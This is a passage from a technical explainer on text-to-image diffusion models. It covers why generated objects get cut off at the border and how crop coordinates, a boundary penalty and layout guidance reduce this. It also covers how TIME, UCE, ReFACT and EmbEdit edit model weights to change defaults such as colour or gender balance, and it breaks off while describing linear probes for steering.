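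This is good evidence that cropping can cause incompleteness and that training on whole pictures can reduce it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the original 45.7% came from cropping, because both copies started from a model that had already finished its main training on far more pictures. The 4% figure may also be too low for the original data, because attractive photographs are probably better framed than average. Counting incomplete objects in the training pictures after the original crop would help settle the question. If the rate rose from 4% to around 45%, cropping would be enough to explain the original figure.

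The crop itself may matter more than its random position. Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024), in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*, report that when the square is always cut from the centre, people lose their heads or feet and swords lose their hilts and points. Switching to random crops helped "only slightly". A random crop sometimes includes the head, which a centre crop of a tall portrait regularly removes.

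*Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from other models. When models trained mainly on square or tightly cropped pictures generated very wide or very tall ones, objects were often cut off at the edges. The paper's own model, trained on pictures in their original shapes, framed objects more naturally. This comparison is based on example pictures rather than a count, and the models also differ in design.

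### Keeping the crop out of the results

Cropping is still useful to developers because it produces several different training examples from one picture and can improve the usual quality scores. *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models* (Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) compared mild crops with crops that kept only 40% to 60% of each picture. The tight crops gave worse results at low resolution, where the model never saw a whole picture. But after further training at high resolution, the model that had started with tight crops did better on FID, one of the usual scores, by almost 0.2 points. FID does not count missing parts, so a developer who relies on it could choose a training method that makes objects less complete.

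One remedy is aspect-ratio bucketing, which sorts training pictures into groups of similar shape. Each batch comes from a single group, so shapes can vary between batches. NovelAI's groups include one of 768 by 512 pixels, which fits the photograph of the car exactly and keeps the whole car in view. Most pictures still need trimming to fit their group, but Ossa and colleagues report that this usually removes less than 32 pixels.

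SDXL instead keeps the crops and gives the model information about them. For each training picture, the program records how many pixels the crop removed from the top and from the left:

$$c_{\text{crop}} = (c_{\text{top}}, c_{\text{left}})$$

The model converts the two crop values into a longer list of numbers and adds this list to the signal that gives the network the picture's noise level. The network can then learn to associate a large value of $c_{\text{left}}$ with, for example, a car missing its left end. During generation, the program sets both values to zero, as if nothing had been cropped. A user who wants an object cut off at the side can choose other values to simulate a crop.

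A cropped image can still have crop coordinates of zero. If the square comes from the far left of a wide photograph, $c_{\text{left}}$ is zero although the right side is missing. This may be one reason SDXL still leaves 18% of objects incomplete. *Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings* (2025) describes a version that records the position of all four sides of the crop.

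It is also uncertain how much of SDXL's lower rate comes from the crop coordinates. SDXL has a much larger network than Stable Diffusion 2, and its last stage of training used pictures sorted by shape. Podell and colleagues say that after that stage the coordinates work only over a small range, usually 64 pixels.

The coordinates also make SDXL tend to put objects in the centre. Podell and colleagues intended this for single objects, and chose zero because the main object in a large collection of pictures is usually near the middle. Xu and colleagues found that the same tendency can cause errors when a prompt names two things. In their examples, a guitar becomes entangled with its player and a dog with its ball, apparently because the model puts both in the same place. They show only a few such pictures and do not measure how often this happens.

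Telling a model how a picture was prepared can also change more than developers intend. SDXL receives each training picture's original size and crop coordinates. Berrada and colleagues trained a model with this kind of size information and found that changing only the stated size, with the same starting noise, also changed the content of the generated pictures. Withholding the size during the early denoising steps, when the content takes shape, greatly reduced the problem. The same method would not suit crop coordinates, because framing has to be settled early.

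### Pushing objects away from the border

For a model that is already in use, Xu and colleagues propose a fix without retraining. It changes the latent, the compressed noisy picture, while generation is under way. It relies on attention maps, which show the attention weights region by region: a cross-attention map for the object's name, and a self-attention map for each region of the picture. For a picture that takes 50 denoising steps, the method does the following in each of the first five:

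1. It runs the network on the current latent and takes the cross-attention map for the object's name, on a grid of 16 by 16 regions.
2. It smooths this map and uses a clustering algorithm to pick ten points spread over the emerging object.
3. It takes the self-attention maps of these ten points and averages them, which gives a better outline of the object's extent.
4. It calculates a penalty for each of the two maps. The penalty is high if the object is active near the border and low if it is active further in.
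5. It adjusts the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the two penalties, then carries out the normal denoising step.

The remaining 45 steps run as usual. The penalty for each map is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha A_{\text{sur}} - \beta A_{\text{inter}}$$

where $A_{\text{sur}}$ is the activation in the area around the border and $A_{\text{inter}}$ is the activation in a randomly chosen area inside it. The weights are 1.2 for the border and, apparently, 0.4 for the interior (the paper prints the same symbol for both values). Suppose that the activation is 0.6 near the border and 0.3 inside. The penalty is $1.2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$. If the object moves inwards and the two values become 0.2 and 0.7, the penalty falls to $-0.04$.

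The adjustment to the latent $z_t$ is

$$z'_t = z_t - \eta_t \nabla_{z_t}\left(\mathcal{L}^{\text{cross}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{self}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{z_t}$ gives the change in the latent that would raise the total penalty fastest, so the method moves the latent the opposite way. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks over time, and the network's weights stay fixed. Five steps can be enough because a picture's rough layout forms early, as Yamamoto and colleagues' results also suggest.

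| Model | Incomplete before | Incomplete with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.7% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 45.5% | 17.3% |
| SDXL | 18.3% | 7.1% |

These figures come from 1,200 prompts, 360 of which name two to five objects. In the main comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rate fell from 45.7% to 17.3%, while the average time per picture rose about 4%, from 5.51 to 5.75 seconds. The further fall for SDXL suggests that the penalty works alongside crop coordinates. The prompts name small and medium-sized physical objects, so the results may not carry over to buildings or landscapes.

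The method works much better with both kinds of attention map. With only the cross-attention penalty, 34.7% of objects were incomplete, an improvement of 11 percentage points, but bathtubs and hats stayed at the edge. With only the self-attention penalty, 38.7% were incomplete, an improvement of 7 points. Together, the two penalties lowered the rate by more than 28 points, probably because the cross-attention map identifies the object and the self-attention map shows how far it extends.

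### Drawing a box for the object

Layout-guided methods can also keep an object inside the picture. A user or language model specifies a box for each object, and the method makes the image model draw the object there. GLIGEN adds trained layers that take the box as input, while Layout Guidance and BoxDiff steer the attention of existing models towards the box. Xu and colleagues tested seven layout-guided methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

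| Method | Language model plans the layout | Incomplete, judged by people | Incomplete, judged by a model | Seconds per picture | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | No | 45.7% | 32.0% | 5.51 | 0.714 |
| Layout Guidance | No | 42.1% | 35.7% | 24.02 | 0.654 |
| BoxDiff | No | 39.1% | 29.8% | 7.18 | 0.674 |
| RPG | Yes | 35.4% | 30.5% | 8.54 | 0.653 |
| GLIGEN | No | 34.2% | 27.9% | 8.74 | 0.672 |
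| LayoutLLM | Yes | 32.7% | 28.6% | 10.44 | 0.594 |
| LayoutGPT | Yes | 30.3% | 31.5% | 14.36 | 0.631 |
| SLD | Yes | 27.1% | 23.1% | 9.54 | 0.694 |
| Boundary penalty | No | 17.3% | 11.7% | 5.75 | 0.703 |

The times exclude the language model's work, so the four methods that use one take longer than shown. The boundary penalty has the lowest rate and the smallest loss of quality. Xu and colleagues designed it to keep objects whole, while the other methods aim to place objects in chosen positions, so the comparison favours the boundary penalty in that respect.

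If the box constraint is weak, the object spills over the sides of the box and may still reach the edge of the picture. If it is strong, the object can look unnatural, like the backpack that floats in mid-air in one of Xu and colleagues' examples. *Directed Diffusion* (2023) reports a similar problem with GLIGEN, where some pictures of a church looked like a small picture of a church pasted into a larger one. The paper's own competing method had the same weakness when its guidance was too strong, and produced an almost square burger. The boundary penalty leaves the model more freedom because it allows any position away from the border.

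The automatic judgements in the table are less reliable than the human ones. For the unmodified model, the language models that judged the images found 32.0% of objects incomplete, while people found 45.7%. The language models also rated Layout Guidance as worse than no intervention, whereas people found it slightly better.

### One default in place of another

The incompleteness rate does not measure variety in position or size, so a model that drew every car small and exactly in the centre would score perfectly. Pushing objects inwards could therefore replace cut-off cars with a new default of cars surrounded by empty space. Choosing the interior area at random may counteract this by pulling objects towards different places in different pictures, but Xu and colleagues do not report how object positions changed.

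The automatic quality scores would be poor at detecting such a default. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CLIP models recognise objects equally well anywhere in a picture. One widely used version was right for 87.6% of pictures with the main object near the centre and 46.0% of pictures with the object elsewhere. All 17 models tested did worse on objects away from the centre. The boundary penalty raised PickScore, a measure of human preference built on a CLIP model, from 20.03 to 23.41, but some of that gain may reflect the objects' position rather than their completeness.

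To test directly whether the penalty makes compositions more uniform, one could generate many pictures with and without it, from the same seeds, and compare the object's position and size. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) similarly measures composition by the object's centre, size and distance from the viewer. It found that choosing suitable seeds makes compositions more varied, which could offset some of any uniformity the penalty causes. The test should also include prompts such as "a close-up of a car's headlight" or "a horse leaning into the frame", since a penalty on the border could prevent the cropping that the user asked for.

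The original photographs are a sensible standard for both features. Xu and colleagues found incomplete objects in only 4% of the photographs they inspected, so SDXL with the penalty, at 7.1%, comes close. A good fix would also match the range of positions in those photographs, where a car may be off to one side but still fully in view. For someone who types only "a car", a whole car near the middle is a better default than half a car at the edge, but a designer who needs twenty varied pictures might find the centred default nearly as limiting as the cropped one.

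### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published how often any image model released in 2025 or 2026 leaves objects incomplete. The most recent model in Xu and colleagues' count is Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024.

Newer open models may produce incomplete objects less often, judging by how their developers describe training them. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes grouping pictures of similar shape so that only a few pixels need trimming, although the developers introduced this partway through training. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) fits each picture to the available shape that keeps the most of it. *Mage-Flow* (2026) trains on pictures of different shapes and sizes together, without fixed groups. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a method for training image models on home computers, still cuts random squares from pictures, but it gives the network a map of where each square came from, which lets the user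 zoom or shift the view during generation.

None of this shows how often the leading closed models produce incomplete objects, and training on whole pictures does not guarantee whole objects. Measuring how often this happens would still require human judges, because current image-reading models often overlook missing parts. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported that the part was not visible in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people. In most of their mistakes, the models reported the missing part as clearly visible. A car that runs off the edge of the picture may be easier to notice than a kettle without a spout, but a model that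 has learned that cars have rear ends could still report a cropped-out rear end as visible.

Automatic judges can also mistake whole objects for incomplete ones. *ANON* (2026), a system that improves the composition of photographs by extending them outwards, uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 to describe which objects the frame cuts off. In a review of descriptions flagged by a second check, the most common error was describing a whole object near the border as cut off. Such errors would inflate the incompleteness rate of a model that places whole objects near the edge, and make a method that pushes everything inwards look better than it is.

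## Changing a default by editing the model's weights

The boundary penalty doesn't change a model's weights, so it has to run again for every picture. A company that wants a different default for all its users can instead change the weights once. Orgad and colleagues designed TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which they believe was the first such method for image generators. It needs no new pictures or training, only two prompts. The source prompt leaves a feature unspecified ("a pack of roses"), and the destination prompt specifies it ("a pack of blue roses").

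### How TIME calculates the new weights

TIME edits $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. The program works through four steps and repeats the last two in every cross-attention layer:

1. It runs both prompts through the text encoder.
2. It pairs each token of the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt. The embedding of "roses" in "a pack of roses" is $c_i$, and its partner is $c_i^*$, the embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses". The program discards the embedding of "blue", which has no partner.
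3. It multiplies the destination embeddings by the old matrices, which gives the wanted keys $k_i^* = W_K c_i^*$ and values $v_i^* = W_V c_i^*$.
4. It solves for new matrices that turn the source embeddings into approximately these keys and values.

The edit works even though the program discards "blue", because the encoder has already added some of that word's meaning to the embedding of "roses". The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads a prompt from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it, as Arad, Orgad and Belinkov explain in *ReFACT* (2023). The embeddings of "a", "pack" and "of" are therefore the same in both prompts, and most of the change has to come through "roses".

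For the values, the new matrix $W'_V$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} \|W'_V c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W'_V - W_V\|_F^2$$

The first part measures how far the source prompt's values still are from the wanted ones. The second part adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily those changes count. Setting the derivative to zero gives the only minimum:

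$$W'_V = \left(\lambda W_V + \sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i^* c_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{l} c_i c_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The formula for $W'_K$ is the same, with keys in place of values. Because the formulas give the new matrices directly, a consumer graphics card can change all of them in about 0.4 seconds. These matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion network's parameters.

### Why an edit spreads to other words

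The formula is easier to understand for a single token with embedding $c$ and wanted value $v^*$. It then reduces to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the wanted value and the old one. Multiplying the new matrix by $c$ gives the word's new value, which closes a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\lambda + \|c\|^2)$ of that gap. If $c$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the fraction is $1/1.1$, or about 91%.

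The same matrix also processes every other word. A word with embedding $d$ gets the new value

$$W'd = Wd + \frac{c \cdot d}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,(v^* - Wc)$$

If $d$ also has length 1 and its cosine with $c$ is 0.8, its value moves by $0.8/1.1$ of the original gap, or 73%. With a cosine of 0.2, it moves by 18%. In both cases the value moves in the same direction, from ordinary roses towards blue ones.

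Suppose that "rosebush" and "tulips" both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "roses". The edit pushes both equally far towards blue, because the formula depends only on how similar the embeddings are. This is generality for the rosebush, since the edit is supposed to carry over to related prompts, but a loss of specificity for the tulips.

Changing $\lambda$ doesn't remove the problem. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduces the shift from 91% to 50% for the roses, from 73% to 40% for the tulips and from 18% to 10% for the rosebush, so the tulips still move 0.8 times as far as the roses. A larger $\lambda$ can still help, because a flower probably changes colour only once its shift is large enough. With $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 45%, the roses would turn blue and the tulips would keep their colour, but the rosebush wouldn't turn blue either.

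Real embeddings must be much longer than 1. Orgad and colleagues tried different values of $\lambda$ on eight edits that they kept apart for tuning:

| $\lambda$ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

With embeddings of length 1, a $\lambda$ of 100 would move the roses by only 1% of the gap, yet the edits still carried over to most related prompts. The percentages in the worked example illustrate how an edit spreads, not the effect of a particular $\lambda$ in Stable Diffusion. Real prompts also contain several tokens, and some, such as those in "a pack of", have wanted values equal to their old ones. These tokens help keep the matrix's outputs for them close to the old values, so the edit spreads less to words that resemble them.

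### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The test set, TIMED, has 147 pairs of source and destination prompts. Each pair comes with five related prompts whose pictures should change after the edit and five neighbouring prompts whose pictures should not. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the related prompts include "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", and the neighbours are a cat, a bunny, a hyena, a fox and a wolf. The results below cover the 104 pairs for which the unedited model generated good enough pictures, with CLIP as the classifier. Efficacy is the share of pictures generated from the source prompt that show the new attribute.

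| | Unedited model, source prompts | Unedited model, attribute named | After TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 94.7% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edit nearly always worked on its own prompt and carried over to about two thirds of the pictures for related prompts. However, specificity, measured on neighbouring prompts that the edit should leave unchanged, fell by 22 percentage points. These prompts are a severe test, since few people who edit how a model draws dogs will then ask it for hyenas. The edits did little harm on ordinary MS-COCO captions. FID, where lower is better, went from 12.67 to 12.10, and the score for how well pictures match their captions fell only from 31.24 to 30.88. But each edited model was tested on only about 289 captions, and few of them can have mentioned anything close to the edited object,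 so these averages would barely change even if the edit had altered similar objects by mistake.

TIME's success rate on an edit had a correlation of 0.73 with the unedited model's success rate on the destination prompt, so it worked best where the model already drew that prompt well. This limits TIME's use for the incomplete objects of the previous section. An edit from "a car" to "a complete car" needs a destination prompt that produces whole cars, and asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a complete" object barely lowered the incompleteness rate.

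Orgad and colleagues found that ordinary training of the text encoder towards the same targets did worse than the formula and took ten minutes per edit. On the eight tuning edits, the best run reached 57.9% generality and 47.4% specificity, and the pictures were often incoherent.

A company would probably want to change many defaults in one model. The formula allows this because the program can add up the terms for all the edits and solve once. With 82 edits and a $\lambda$ of 1,000, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47% because each edit slightly affects other prompts and these effects add up.

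### Aiming for an even split

For a profession, the aim may be a mixture of genders instead of a new default, since replacing a model's male CEOs with female ones would only reverse the bias. TIME can move "a CEO" only part of the way from its old value to that of "a female CEO", so that the starting noise can determine whether the picture shows a man or a woman.

Orgad and colleagues tried this on 35 professions. For each one, they searched for the $\lambda$ that gave an almost even gender split for "A photo of a [profession]", then tested the edit on five other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". If $F$ is the percentage of pictures that show women, the bias score is $|F - 50|/50$, so 0 means an even split and 1 means everyone pictured has the same gender.

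| | Women before | Women, edited alone | Women, all 35 edited together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Average bias score, all 35 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Editing one profession at a time halved the average bias, but the edits for teachers and lawyers overshot, so that most teachers in the images were men and most lawyers were women. This is possibly because the researchers tuned each edit on a single prompt, while the share of women depends on the wording: "A painting of a baker" gave 36% women and "a baker in the workplace" gave 76%. The right strength also varied by profession, from a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks, so nobody can set it in advance.

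Editing all the professions together with one shared $\lambda$ removed only a small part of the bias. The edits interfered with one another, as the one-token formula predicts for words with similar embeddings. For example, the edit that made software developers female more often also made CEOs female more often.

The edits had little effect on prompts that specified a gender. After edits towards men, prompts of the form "a female [profession]" still produced women in 99.7% of pictures. After edits towards women, prompts that asked for men produced men in 88.4% of pictures, down from 94%.

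### Naming what must stay the same

TIME's penalty resists all changes to the matrix equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of things to protect. For a set $E$ of embeddings to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W' c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W' c_j - W c_j\|_2^2$$

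This also has a direct solution:

$$W' = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W c_j c_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

If the preserved vectors are just the coordinate axes, scaled to length $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the formula turns back into TIME's.

A preserve list can separate words that TIME can't. Suppose tulips, which have a cosine of 0.8 with roses, are on the list, and a tiny general penalty makes the solution unique. The roses then move almost all the way to blue, and the tulips hardly move. But the new matrix can change words outside the list more than before. Suppose "carnations" has a cosine of 0.6 with "roses" and 0.3 with "tulips". Without the list, carnations would move by about 60% of the gap. With tulips protected, they move by $(0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.3)/(1 - 0.8^2)$, which is 100%. In practice, a long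 list probably covers most nearby words. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles, some artists were on neither the erase list nor the preserve list, and UCE changed their styles less than the rival methods did.

To balance professions, UCE adds weighted embeddings of the wanted attributes to the profession's embedding, $c$. For gender, the target is $W(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the embeddings of "male" and "female". UCE generates test pictures, counts the men and women with CLIP, adjusts $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and edits again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the wanted split, UCE adds it to the preserve list so that later edits don't undo the change. UCE can also balance more than two attributes at once, which TIME can't.

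The average bias scores for 35 professions were:

| Method | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 0.67 |
| TIME | 0.44 |
| TIME with a preserve list | 0.31 |
| UCE | 0.22 |

More than half of UCE's advantage over TIME thus comes from the preserve list, and the rest from repeated measurement and adjustment. The adjustment holds only for the words it covers. In the unedited model, "person" produced images of men half the time and "successful person" 88% of the time. Adding an adjective to the prompt could therefore skew a profession that the edit had balanced.

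Making too many edits also degrades the images. The researchers erased some of 1,000 artists from the model and preserved the rest. After 100 erasures, FID was 15.09, close to the unedited model's 14.49. After 500, it was 72.40, and the images no longer matched their captions well.

### Editing the text encoder

TIME and UCE change how the image network uses the text encoder's output. Arad and colleagues instead edit the encoder itself. Besides attention, each encoder layer contains a small network that processes one token at a time. They treat this network's second matrix as a store that returns a value for each key. For "The President of the United States", the key represents the office and the value represents the person who holds it.

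ReFACT changes one entry in one layer:

1. It runs several prompts that contain the phrase through the encoder and averages the phrase's keys into a single key $k^*$.
2. It searches for a value $v^*$ that brings the encoder's summary of the prompt close to that of the target, such as "Joe Biden", and keeps it away from the old answer and from unrelated captions such as "A cat".
3. It writes the pair into the matrix with a formula.

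The second step involves some optimisation, but only of one list of numbers. The formula for the third step is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

This is TIME's one-token formula except for the matrix $C$, whose inverse gives less weight to directions that are common among the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. For example, two flower names may have similar keys partly because both are plural nouns. TIME gives this similarity full weight and ReFACT gives it little, so ReFACT's edit should spread less to words that are alike only in such general ways.

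On TIMED, with a stronger CLIP model as judge, the results were:

| | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |

ReFACT was much better than TIME at generality and slightly better at specificity, although it changed only 0.24% of the model's parameters. An edit to "a cat" carried over to kittens. After an edit that made apples look like avocados, the prompt "an apple and a lemon" still produced a normal lemon. ReFACT did worse than TIME at small changes to a face, where it tended to turn the person into somebody else.

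*Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) introduces EmbEdit, which edits an earlier stage of the model. Before a text encoder considers the context, it looks up each token in a table and retrieves a fixed list of numbers. EmbEdit changes only the row for the edited word. It compares the encoder's output for "a photo of bear" and "a photo of polar bear", then adjusts the row for "bear" step by step until the difference has shrunk to 20% or 30% of its original size. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this requires training 768 numbers, or 0.002% of the model. Restoring the old row undoes the edit.

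To check that this table holds defaults, the researchers had ChatGPT list 100 red and 100 yellow objects. A simple classifier, given only an object's row, predicted the right colour for 90% of the 40 objects it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was small, but the gap is wide. It means that the row for "apple" carries some information about red, but it doesn't show that the row is the main reason the model draws apples red.

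A prompt that doesn't contain an edited token gives exactly the same picture as before. The edit for "bear" can't change pictures of a panda, whereas TIME produced pictures with a panda's head on a polar bear's body. The measurements below are from He and colleagues, who applied each edit either to a fresh copy of the model or to a copy that already had the earlier edits.

| Model | Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
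|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TIME | Single | 87.2% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EmbEdit | Single | 93.2% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ReFACT | Accumulated | 76.4% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EmbEdit | Accumulated | 96.6% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| SDXL | TIME | Single | 81.0% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| SDXL | EmbEdit | Single | 92.9% | 77.9% | 87.7% |
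| SDXL | ReFACT | Accumulated | 51.4% | 35.9% | 90.6% |
| SDXL | EmbEdit | Accumulated | 90.6% | 89.2% | 76.9% |

Even EmbEdit lowered specificity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 88.6% to 77.1%. Prompts without an edited token can't change, so the whole loss must come from neighbouring prompts that contain one. For example, to make strawberry the default flavour of ice cream, EmbEdit has to change the embeddings of both "ice" and "cream", and afterwards "a bucket of ice" comes out red.

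EmbEdit's changes therefore spread through shared tokens, while TIME's spread through similar meanings. Relying on shared tokens can also make an edit too narrow, since an edit to "dog" doesn't affect "puppy" at all. To test accumulated edits, the researchers removed 27 of the 104 test pairs. They removed the "dog" pair on the grounds that "puppy" means something different, and other removed pairs involved odd requests such as a blue banana. The accumulated results come from this easier test, so they can't show that EmbEdit improves as edits accumulate.

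TIME is missing from the accumulated rows because it reduced both models to pure noise. This is consistent with the 82 simultaneous edits described above, because the penalty in a simultaneous edit ties the result to the original matrix. In a series, each edit starts from the last edited matrix, so nothing stops the matrix from drifting away from the original.

It is less clear how well ReFACT handles many edits. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits in a row and found that quality was nearly the same as with single edits, which is better than the 76.4% in the table. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the success of TIME, UCE and ReFACT all dropped quickly as the number of edits grew. Its own method, which also edits the text encoder, can handle more than 1,000 edits at once, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion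 Models* (2025).

He and colleagues report that EmbEdit lowered the gender bias score for six professions from 0.60 to 0.12, compared with 0.31 for TIME and 0.39 for UCE. They chose the strength of each edit by hand. An automatic version reached only 0.44 and left 92% of housekeepers female. Tuning by hand seems to matter at least as much as where the model is edited.

### Could an edit remove the chopsticks?

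None of these experiments tried to change an object that a model adds beside a dish. The food edits in TIMED change the food itself, for example from a pizza to a square pizza. The nearest case is an edit by Orgad and colleagues that changed the surroundings rather than the subject, by putting cows on a beach. With a low $\lambda$, the edit also put goats on a beach.

Erasing "chopsticks" from the model might not remove them from pictures whose prompts don't mention them. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object, such as French horns and golf balls, one at a time. An image classifier recognised the objects in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% afterwards, while its accuracy on the other nine kinds stayed about the same. But the prompts in that test named the object. UCE changes the key and value of the word it erases, and "a photo of green curry with rice" doesn't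 contain the word "chopsticks". If the model adds chopsticks because of the word "curry", they would probably stay, while someone who asked for chopsticks with ramen would no longer get them.

The edit would have to target the dish. For a Thai curry, the source could be "a green curry" and the destination "a spoon and fork beside a green curry". The utensils come first because the encoder processes text from left to right, so the embedding of "curry" can include information only from the words before it. In "a green curry with a spoon and fork", the utensils could affect the edit only through the marker that ends the prompt. "A green curry without chopsticks" would be a poor destination because image models handle negation badly.

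Such an edit could easily spread to the wrong dishes. The names of Asian dishes probably have similar embeddings, so TIME might also remove chopsticks from images of ramen. UCE's preserve list could include ramen, pho and the word "chopsticks", but someone has to think of every dish that belongs there. EmbEdit would leave ramen unchanged but would alter every other dish with "curry" in its name. For pad thai, it would have to edit "pad" and "thai", which would also affect images of launch pads and Thai temples.

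An edit also can't add an image that the model is unable to generate. Image models can barely generate dishes such as eru or banku, so there is no good destination prompt to copy from. If a dish is eaten in several ways, the edited model should produce a mixture of them. This needs the same tuning as the professions, and someone must decide what the mixture should be.

A fair test would count utensils before and after the edit, as in the section on cultural objects, for the edited dish, similar dishes and prompts that specify chopsticks. Using CLIP to choose which of two captions better matches the image could easily miss a fork, because a fork takes up very little of the picture.

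### Do these edits work on newer models?

TIME relies on keys and values that depend only on the prompt. In the shared attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, the text tokens also take in information from the image being generated, so they change from layer to layer. An edit that fits the initial text embeddings may fit less well a few layers later. If self-attention determines the details that the prompt leaves open, then even in the older models an edit to cross-attention only changes how likely each outcome is.

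In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) used UCE to remove objects and artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev. After they removed an object, an image-reading model failed to find it in 84.5% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87.5% of those from FLUX. But the share of other objects that it recognised also fell, from about 95% to 82% in both models. LocoEdit, a related method that edits only the layers most relevant to the concept, removed the object in fewer than 40% of the pictures.

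UCE's success rate at removing styles from FLUX was 67.4%, but the edit seems to have had no effect, because the judge had failed to recognise the requested style in 68.2% of the unedited model's pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of pictures in which the judge didn't recognise the style rose from 37.9% before the edit to 61.8% after it, which points to a real change. When Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles one after another, the results of both UCE and LocoEdit got sharply worse, much as accumulated TIME edits had ruined the older models.

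These experiments removed things that the prompt named. The only test of changing a default in a transformer model is EmbEdit's on FLUX.1 dev. FLUX's structure matters less to EmbEdit because the method edits the text encoders' lookup tables, which are used before the image network runs. FLUX has two encoders, so an edit changes 4,864 numbers. For single edits, efficacy was 98.1%, generality 68.4% and specificity 73.4%, and each was about three points lower when edits accumulated. The EmbEdit paper gives no figures for unedited FLUX, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall in specificity the edits caused. An edited default can take hold in a transformer model, but it carried over to related prompts much less reliably than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where generality was 82.7%.

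Only the companies that own the leading closed models could edit their weights, and none of these studies covers such a model. Editing the image network in these models might also fail to change the default. If a planning stage has already turned "roses" into "red roses", a new default for plain "roses" would not apply.

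## Reading and steering the choice while the image forms

A weight edit is made before denoising starts and affects every picture. Researchers can instead work with the model's activations while a picture is forming. They can use the activations to predict how the model will fill in a detail the prompt left open, and they can change the activations to get a different result, which is called steering. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a program can turn it on for one picture and off for the next.

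### Predicting an unprompted choice

Zaleska and colleagues based their method, ICM (Implicit Choice-Modification), on linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the finished picture from the activations at one layer and one denoising step. For gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model generates about 3,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", and the program saves the activations.
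2. An image classifier labels each finished picture as showing a man or a woman.
3. The program averages each layer's activations over all positions in the picture, which leaves one list of numbers $h$ per layer and step.
4. For each layer and step, it fits a logistic regression, which finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the picture turns out to show a man and low when it shows a woman.
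5. It ranks the layers by the accuracy of their probes.

Averaging discards the position of everything in the picture, but it reduces the data for one layer from 183 gigabytes to about 0.2. Fitting the probes then takes about 14 minutes on a 288-core computer.

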